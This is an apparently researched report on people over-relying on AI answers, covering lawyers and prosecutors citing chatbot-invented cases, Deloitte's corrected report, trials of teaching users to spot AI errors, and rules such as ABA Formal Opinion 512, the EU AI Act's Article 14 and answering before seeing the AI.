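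Deloitte supplied a corrected version dated 26 September. The news site Region reports that the department posted it on 3 October, before a long weekend, with more than a dozen errors removed. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". According to People Matters' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI generated report errors*, a new appendix disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o under the department's licence. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the Department of Finance asked the firm for more information.

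Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the corrections do not affect the findings. That may well be true, because the review was mainly about software and business rules, which legal scholarship can't prove or disprove. But if Deloitte could remove those references without changing a finding, the findings never depended on them. The references made the report look better researched than it was, like the "ceremonial citations" that Finnish journalists found in chatbot answers.

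### What the lawyers said

Some lawyers believed the tool had already checked the citations. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose firm cited nonexistent authorities in eight court filings. She mistakenly thought her AI tool was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Even a real connection would not have prevented every error, as *Farris* shows. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites tests published in 2025 in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Current tools may do better, but a legal publisher's name is still no evidence that a particular sentence is correct.

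Other lawyers relied on a colleague. The lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata* trusted the man who had done the research. In an English extradition case in 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two nonexistent authorities, and the Law Gazette reports that a junior barrister repeated both in a later document. When one lawyer copies another's citation, both appear to vouch for it, even if neither has looked it up. The judge accepted the CPS's apology, but Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes his concern about "the serious consequences that an error of this nature might have had".

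Another CPS case shows how an AI answer can enter legal work through an ordinary web search. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute six days later, and nobody noticed the fake citation until the CPS gave the record to the boy's lawyers in October. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges found the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome.

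Deadlines also contributed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer told the judge that he had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge fined the other two lawyers but not him. But lack of time cannot explain every case. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on his draft and could have used some of that time to open the two decisions.

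The lawyers in *Mata* did try to check their citations, but they asked the chatbot itself, which can generate a false assurance as easily as a fake case.

Even a court's warning does not always stop lawyers from citing fake cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised not to repeat the mistake. He then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

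These explanations are not neutral evidence, because they come from people hoping to limit their punishment. Judges treat honest carelessness more leniently than deceit. Elrod (2026), chief judge of another US appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that a lawyer sanctioned over unsupported quotations and citations would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Lawyers therefore have more incentive to say that they were new to the tool or trusted a colleague than to say that they expected nobody to check.

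That expectation could still explain some of the behaviour. Suppose looking up a citation takes a lawyer five minutes, worth about $17 at $200 an hour, and a fake costs her $3,000 if it is discovered. If every fake were discovered, checking would save her money on average whenever more than about 1 citation in 180 is fake. If only one fake in ten is discovered, the threshold rises to about 1 in 18. Her client may lose the case because of a fake, so checking is worthwhile for him at a much lower rate of fakes.

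### How many cases there are

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a database of court decisions from around the world. It includes decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. The database listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

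Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) classified 64 per cent of the entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as people without a lawyer and 18 per cent as lawyers or their firms. The rest were mixed or unclear. A person without legal training may not know where to look up a case, so the total number of entries overstates how often professionals skipped a check they knew how to make.

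Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Among those with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, including awards of legal fees. But on 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, though Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) lists other serious misconduct.

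US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. Lawyers could have become more careless, more of them could be using AI, or courts and researchers could be catching more of the errors. AI use has certainly grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, since opposing lawyers now know what to look for and Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker. He started searching for cases only in 2025, so he may have missed more of the earlier ones.

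The number of published decisions about fake cases can rise even while lawyers become more careful. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 1 in 200 contains a fake case, and 1 in 10 of those leads to a published decision, for a total of 50 decisions. The next year they file 200,000 briefs, only 1 in 300 contains a fake case, and 15 per cent of those lead to a decision. The total doubles to 100, although the share of briefs with a fake case has fallen by a third.

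The number of new cases has fallen recently. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

Better models are a plausible cause, but some of the fall may disappear as he adds missing cases. When the database held just over 1,400 cases, he told *Scientific American* that it was growing by about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. His figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are now well above that, which suggests he adds many decisions late. Judges also rule months after lawyers file, so the latest decisions partly reflect older models and habits. For example, the Delaware judge who fined two lawyers in November 2026 was dealing with a brief from the year before.

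### What the records leave out

The database probably underrepresents misdescribed sources, because invented citations are easier to catch. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), which analysed entries up to December 2025, found that invented citations were the most common fault, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Invented citations may still be rarer in the filings themselves. If courts caught 60 per cent of invented cases and 10 per cent of misdescribed ones, and the database held three invented cases for every misdescribed one, the filings would contain twice as many misdescribed cases as invented ones.

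Lawyers can also make a false description of a case harder to find while appearing to correct it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Readers could then no longer catch a false quotation by searching for the exact words, and would have to work out whether each case supported the statement attached to it.

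Counts for the same country also vary with the definition. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. These include witness statements as well as fake precedents (Bot Mutiny, *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales*, 2026). One police officer asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep, which was misuse of AI but not over-reliance on a wrong answer. Lee's 100 entries cover the whole UK and include suspected and disputed cases.

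These counts can't give a rate of over-reliance, because nobody knows how many wrong answers lawyers received. A lawyer who looks up an invented case and deletes it before filing leaves no trace in a judgment, and neither does one whose AI research was correct. The 587 entries amount to about one for every 2,200 of the more than 1.3 million lawyers in the United States, but most errors may have gone unnoticed. Under-reliance leaves even less evidence, because courts don't record when a lawyer rejects a genuine precedent because a chatbot found it and then loses a case she could have won.

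## Trials of user education

Some of the lawyers who filed documents containing AI errors said that they were new to the tool or had misunderstood what it checked. Lessons should help people like them, and researchers have tried several kinds. Some teach general facts about AI errors, such as that chatbots invent sources. Others let people practise on a system and find out where it went wrong. Others teach ways of checking, such as looking up who runs a website. A useful lesson leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, but few trials report both outcomes.

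### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Research on user education began before ChatGPT. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning people that a model does worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Their 2022 paper, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how lessons in machine learning affect the way ordinary people use a model's predictions. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite the 2021 result and a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru's own lesson, about ChatGPT, did not reduce over-reliance on its incorrect recommendations.

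In October 2024, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school took part in an online trial. Nineteen, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT predicts words, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. All 36 then did eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT solution that they could use or reject. Four of the solutions were wrong. Nineteen of the 36 students accepted one of these, which gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams.

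Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8 per cent of the right solutions, compared with 19.1 per cent, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If anything, the lesson made students worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, since the gap between the acceptance rates for the two was 25 points without the lesson and about 14 points with it.

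The experiment is too small to show whether the lesson reduces over-reliance. Its results are compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. Reliably detecting a true difference of 7 points would take roughly 250 students in each group. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general, because over-reliance should then have fallen too. But it did fall, by an amount they could not distinguish from zero, so general suspicion remains a reasonable explanation.

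Doubting ChatGPT also did little to help these students. When they rejected a wrong solution, they found the right one only 32 per cent of the time. When they rejected a right solution, they could not solve the puzzle, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. At these rates, a student would solve about 3.8 of the eight puzzles without the lesson and 3.2 with it. Removing the option exaggerates the lesson's harm, because a student who doubts a right answer in real life can still return to it.

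### A warning that worked, and why

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, got better results from even shorter messages. Participants pretended to be doctors and classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A label above each picture gave an AI recommendation, which was right for 50 of the 60 pictures. The 10 pictures with wrong recommendations all had the same 60/40 mix of colours.

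In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read neither. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table compares these trials with the Estonian one. For the tissue experiments, the figures for correct advice come from the pictures with the opposite 40/60 mix, which were about as hard to judge.

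| Trial | Wrong advice followed, no warning | Wrong advice followed, with warning | Right advice rejected, no warning | Right advice rejected, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, 36 students | 56% | 49% | 19% | 37% |
| Vicente and Matute, first experiment ("20% wrong") | 29% | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | 30% | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 35% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

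In the first two tissue experiments, people followed much less wrong advice and about as much right advice as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart. In the third, with 243 people, the warning from the second experiment made no clear difference while the AI was on.

The warning worked largely because the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Participants who worked without the AI misclassified only 4 per cent of the pictures it got wrong, so the warning only had to make people look properly. A student with a hard puzzle, or someone reading a chatbot's summary of a drug trial, can look carefully and still miss the error.

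Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising the rate of success. They may be right, but people who read "80 per cent correct" followed 20 per cent of the wrong advice, and the difference between them and those who read "20 per cent wrong" was well within chance. An employer still has some reason to put the error rate in a notice, since doing so takes no extra effort.

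Vicente and Matute also tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes once they stop using it. After 60 pictures, the researchers switched the AI off and had everyone classify 25 more. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning got 24 per cent of the tricky pictures wrong, compared with 15 per cent for those who had read the warning and 6 per cent for those who never had the AI. The researchers think the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

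### Doctors after 20 hours of training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, in which the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

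Doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations contained errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, they lowered them by about 28 points in each. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

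Twenty hours of training clearly did not make these doctors immune, but the trial can't show whether it helped because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 28 points per case, or 45. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a study of 60 doctors, has the same limitation because the researchers varied access to a language model, not training.

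Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested additions to such a course in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong on three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating of the advice. The researchers averaged this rating from those of three language models from different families. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without.

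The traffic light helped people who had already had 20 hours of teaching, probably because it can show a doctor which piece of advice to doubt. A course can only teach her that some of the advice will be wrong. But the traffic light depends on the other models detecting the mistake, and they may detect deliberate errors in a textbook-style case more easily than an error that all language models tend to make.

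### The consultants who had a lesson in prompting

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which gave the uneven boundary of AI's abilities its name, compared people who had a lesson with people who had only the AI. In the experiment, 758 Boston Consulting Group staff did realistic work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts, which included videos and documents.

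The researchers gave about half of the consultants a task designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. The task was to recommend which of its brands a clothing company's chief executive should invest in. A spreadsheet of sales figures seemed to contain everything needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders showed that the figures had to be read differently. GPT-4 tended to miss this and recommend the wrong brand. The consultants had both the spreadsheet and the notes, so they could have checked its recommendation against them.

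Of the participants without AI, 84.5 per cent recommended the right brand, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 alone and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the overview. Each group had about 125 people, so the difference between 70 and 60 per cent could be due to chance. These results don't establish that the overview did harm, but they make a large benefit very unlikely.

This may be because the overview taught people how to get more out of GPT-4, and a consultant who has just learned to write better prompts has reason to expect better answers. On this task, a better prompt could produce a more persuasive case for the wrong brand. A consultant taught to check the answers would have gone back to the interview notes. As a measure of AI, the result is now mainly of historical interest, since models have improved enormously since GPT-4, but many companies still offer prompting courses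 as their main form of AI training.

### Practice in judging answers

The most encouraging trial of teaching took place in a French middle school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. It began with how language models write and why they can be wrong. Pupils spent part of it practising in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer, and then rewrote the prompt or asked something else. The examples were unrelated to the science problems they would get later.

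Two days afterwards, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Unknown to the pupils, half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, which usually led to a vague or incomplete answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a poor prompt as it stood | 66.7% | 51.5% |
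| Used a good prompt as it stood | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

These pupils turned down more of the poor prompts, with little change for the good ones, and their opinion of the chatbot's answers depended more on the quality of the prompt. They were also twice as likely to ask a follow-up question when the first answer was probably inadequate. The SUV buyers with wrong cargo figures failed to ask such questions.

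Pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones, measured by a signal detection index, rose only from 0.28 to 0.53, and that rise could be due to chance. The judgements of the chatbot's answers came only from pupils who had kept the suggested prompt. The workshop changed which pupils kept it, so the two groups compared were no longer quite alike.

The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less diligent than the others, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. The gain was about one mark in 20, which is small enough that such differences could explain it.

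Practice can also backfire. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether people would learn when to rely on an AI system by looking for faults in its advice, much as a programmer debugs code. Participants instead relied on it less in general. The researchers suggest that seeing its weaknesses early put people off. The French pupils saw poor answers too, but they also practised getting better ones, so they learned what to do about a bad answer.

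What users learn from feedback on one system's errors may also not apply to other tasks or systems. He and colleagues point out that a system's performance on one kind of data does not reliably predict its performance on another. A paralegal who learns from a month of corrections that her research tool misquotes judgments will know where to look for errors, but this may not help her when she uses the tool for tax regulations or the company replaces the model. The puzzle solvers who got immediate feedback (along with pay) did become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their puzzles were all of one type.

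### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers spend little time on an unfamiliar website. They open new tabs to find out what other people say about whoever runs it. Education researchers call this lateral reading, as opposed to reading down the page and judging the site by its design, tone or description of itself.

In a field study by Wineburg and colleagues (2022), teachers in an American school district gave six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading as part of a compulsory course on government. The researchers tested 499 high school students before and after. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online content than students in similar classes without them.

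That is a good result on a realistic task, but the students judged websites rather than AI answers, and the skill transfers only partly. Suppose a chatbot says that a supplement lowers cholesterol and cites the Institute for Heart Nutrition. A lateral reader searches for the institute, finds that it belongs to the supplement's manufacturer and discounts the claim. If she had asked about the Birmingham bin strike, checking the source's reputation would not have exposed the error, because the BBC has an excellent reputation but its article did not contain the quotation.

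A lesson on AI answers would need to teach people to check whether the cited page supports the claim, as well as to investigate who published it. It should probably also teach them to search in their own words, since people in the experiments on false news who pasted in a headline got more unreliable sites. Clerc and colleagues excluded checking against outside sources from their workshop. The consultants' overview was about prompting, and the tissue experiments gave people nothing to look up. These trials therefore provide the least evidence on checking outside sources, the method that seems most relevant to cited answers.

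Some researchers think that lessons in checking are too complicated for people to remember. In *Rhyme or reason*, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin designed a simple rule that was easy to remember and carry out, and compared it with traditional media literacy teaching. For AI answers, such a rule might be to find the sentence in the source that supports a claim before repeating the claim. This would take seconds for a quotation but much longer for a statistic that the chatbot had worked out from two tables.

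### Being literate and being taught

Many studies compare people who know a lot about AI with people who know little. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those extremely familiar with it. This comparison does not show that a course in machine learning would make the first group behave like the second.

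People who are literate in AI differ from others in many ways. A doctor who understands machine learning may also be better at statistics, more recently qualified or surer of her own diagnoses, and a course would give her colleague only the knowledge of machine learning. To measure the effect of teaching, researchers have to give lessons to some people and not to others, preferably at random. Yazan and colleagues found higher accuracy among people who understood chatbot jargon, but this does not show that teaching people about AI would make them more accurate. The Estonian experiment tested the effect of teaching.

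Higher AI literacy does not always go with better judgement. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from an AI. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

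The researchers suggest in a statement from Aalto University, where several of them work, that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use the tools well. Someone can know how a model predicts the next word without knowing which of her 20 answers are wrong. Another possibility is that confident people rate themselves highly on everything, including AI literacy. If so, their knowledge did not cause their overconfidence, and a course would not necessarily make other people overconfident.

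This second explanation is plausible because the questionnaires usually ask people to rate themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used items such as "I can choose the most appropriate AI application or product" for a task. The 121 participants gave themselves an average of 5.17 out of 7. Fifteen agreed that they are never alert to privacy and security issues when using AI. Most of the fifteen had probably overlooked the word "never", which is a common problem with negative questions, but their answers still give some reason to doubt the other ratings.

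The French pupils' scores on a questionnaire about their use of AI had practically no correlation with their results on the science problems (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). The workshop changed what pupils did far more than how they rated themselves. The Estonian students reported that they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, and then rejected more than a third of its right answers. An organisation that evaluates its training by asking staff whether they feel better informed could therefore drop a course that works or keep one that doesn't.

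Teaching can also raise people's AI literacy scores without improving the skill that matters here, recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by playing the role of one in training. They rated their AI literacy at 55.2, against 51.4 in a comparison group. The difference was largest for understanding data, while the two groups' ratings for recognising persuasion were about the same.

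### How long a lesson lasts

Most of these trials tested people within minutes of teaching them. The Estonian students went straight from the text to the puzzles, and the later tissue experiments took about 14 minutes in total. Clerc and colleagues waited two days. None of these experiments tested people a month later, when they may have used a chatbot a hundred times and found nothing wrong.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching that exposes students to AI failures in small doses, like a vaccine. It cites evidence from misinformation research that the effects of such "inoculation" against false claims weaken after about 13 days without a reminder, so the effects of teaching about AI failures may also fade. The paper also describes several groups of students who accepted AI output uncritically at the start of a course and questioned it by the middle, but these are a teacher's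 informal observations without a comparison group.

Practice in judging answers and following up on weak ones has the best support so far of any teaching about AI, though mainly from one school. General warnings can work when people can see a mistake for themselves, but are more likely to make them doubt right and wrong answers alike when they can't. Lateral reading has stronger evidence than either, but that evidence is about websites rather than AI answers.

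Whether a workshop is worth the time depends on how long its effect lasts and how it changes the way users treat right answers. Suppose a user sees 24 AI summaries a month, two of which are wrong, and each mistake she accepts costs her $10. A two-hour workshop takes $36 of her time at $18 an hour. If she accepts every answer beforehand and catches one wrong answer in ten afterwards, she saves $2 a month and needs 18 months to recover the cost. If the effect is gone after 13 days, she saves less than a dollar. If the workshop also makes her look up one in ten of the 22 right answers, at $3 a time, she loses $6.60 a month in needless searches. For a lawyer, two hours might cost $400, but avoiding a single $3,000 penalty would recover that seven times over.

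## Rules of use and how well they work

A court, employer or regulator can require people to check AI answers, as well as teach them how. Other rules of use make people certify that they have checked, require a second reader, or ban AI from certain tasks. Researchers have tested few of these rules. They have tested having people answer first and then see the AI's answer, but recent experiments with language models support this practice less clearly than an influential 2021 experiment did.

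### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) in effect requires lawyers to check every source in a court filing. Before submitting anything an AI tool has produced, they must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misstatements of the law. The brief in *Farris* would have failed this standard even though all its cases existed. For other work, lawyers must do an "appropriate degree" of checking, which depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

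Sampling of this kind is a good way to judge a tool, but it is not a reliable way to confirm that a particular document is free of errors. If 3 of the 30 citations in a brief are invented and a lawyer looks up 3 at random, she has a 28 per cent chance of finding a fake. Looking up 10 raises the chance to 72 per cent, which is still too low for a brief she is about to file.

Some judges require lawyers to make a declaration about AI use. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person would check anything it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. A certificate reminds lawyers of their duty and makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. But people can declare only the AI use they know about. If the barrister in *Ayinde* did rely on AI summaries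 without realising it, she could have signed such a certificate in good faith.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales bans the use of generative AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references, under practice note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025. A ban excludes right answers as well as wrong ones. That does little harm for a witness statement, which should contain what the witness remembers, but it would do a lot of harm in legal research. The court allows AI in written submissions if the author verifies that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. The author may not rely solely on a generative AI tool for this, which is what the lawyers in *Mata* did when they asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real.

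The EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it (European Commission, *Article 14*). An example is a camera system that matches a passer-by's face to a watchlist. National or EU lawmakers can lift the requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate, though a false match probably does the most harm in those settings.

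Long before chatbots, radiologists had a rule to make their own assessment before seeing the computer's. In 1998 US regulators approved the ImageChecker, a system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, for use "after the initial reading has been completed". A doctor who has already examined the whole image can use the marks to catch something she missed, and is less likely to skip the unmarked areas.

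The Associated Press's August 2023 guidance requires its journalists to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as "unvetted source material". This is stricter than requiring them to open the AI's links, because they must establish the fact from a source the agency would accept anyway. The rule therefore also protects them when the cited page is wrong.

AI companies also give their users instructions. OpenAI's terms of use, in the version that took effect in December 2024, state, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". The terms do not specify which links to open or how long to spend checking, and OpenAI is unlikely to contact a user who never opens a link.

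### Automation bias and AI literacy in EU law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

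Most of the answers discussed so far fall outside Article 14, because it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in education, asylum or criminal proceedings. A tool that helps judges research the law counts as high-risk, but the same tool in a solicitor's office generally does not, nor does a chatbot that someone asks about parking permits.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept its wording but postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public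 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also limit the duties for some products where other safety laws protect people equally well.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 to organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally, whatever the level of risk. It originally obliged them to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amendment weakened this duty. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

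An employer can therefore comply by offering a course that has no effect. The old wording would also have been hard to enforce, because nobody has established what level of literacy is sufficient, and the trials of teaching are little help in deciding.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that Article 14 places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, although many of its causes lie with the organisation that uses the system. For example, a hospital that gives a doctor four minutes per case can leave too little time to act on even a well-designed warning. The Act requires such organisations to assign oversight to competent people, but not to deal with automation bias specifically. A breach would also be difficult to prove. To show that an official was biased towards the system, a regulator would have to know what she should have decided without it, and many decisions about asylum or benefits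 have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give regulators something to compare a product with.

### Answering first

People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's can compare the two and notice when they disagree. Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people the advice and an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the main comparison pooled all three, so it doesn't isolate the effect of answering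 first.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. All three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people an employer would most want such a rule to help.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test with a language model, in which 70 American doctors worked through difficult cases with a customised GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of doctors to one of two procedures. In one, doctors could consult the AI from the start. In the other, they first wrote down their own assessment using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's assessment and a comparison of the two, and could revise their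 own.

| | AI from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Score before seeing the AI | – | 75% |
| Time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Would use the tool in their daily job | 96% | 95% |

The differences in score and time between starting with the AI and answering first could be due to chance. The margin of error for the score runs from about 8 points in favour of starting with the AI to 2 points in favour of answering first. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test that matters most to patients, doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

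This makes sense because GPT-4 alone scored 87 per cent, while the doctors scored 75 without it. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a procedure that makes her more attached to her own answer can lead her to rely on the AI too little. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps still rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's assessment, though some of the gain may have come from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's assessments, so their trial can't show whether answering first protects doctors from a wrong diagnosis.

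Six doctors in the answer-first group did not follow the procedure for every case. When they were excluded, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case than starting with the AI, a statistically significant difference that adds up to about half an hour over 20 cases a day. The doctors had also pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced its supposedly independent assessment. Someone who wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the AI the question but not their own answer.

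Answering first does not make people good at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two hard questions from the American law school admission test, see advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answer again. They got 36.0 per cent right alone and 46.1 per cent after the advice. If they had chosen correctly whenever either they or the AI was right, they would have reached 62.1 per cent, so they made about two fifths of the possible improvement. When they estimated the number of beans in a jar, the advice did not improve their accuracy. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

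Having enough time may also matter. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment that varied when people could use a language model and how long they had. According to Chen and Gero's *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), the experiment found that starting without the model could support stronger critical thinking, provided people had enough time. The rule is therefore likely to work least well in a busy office, where people are most tempted to skip checking.

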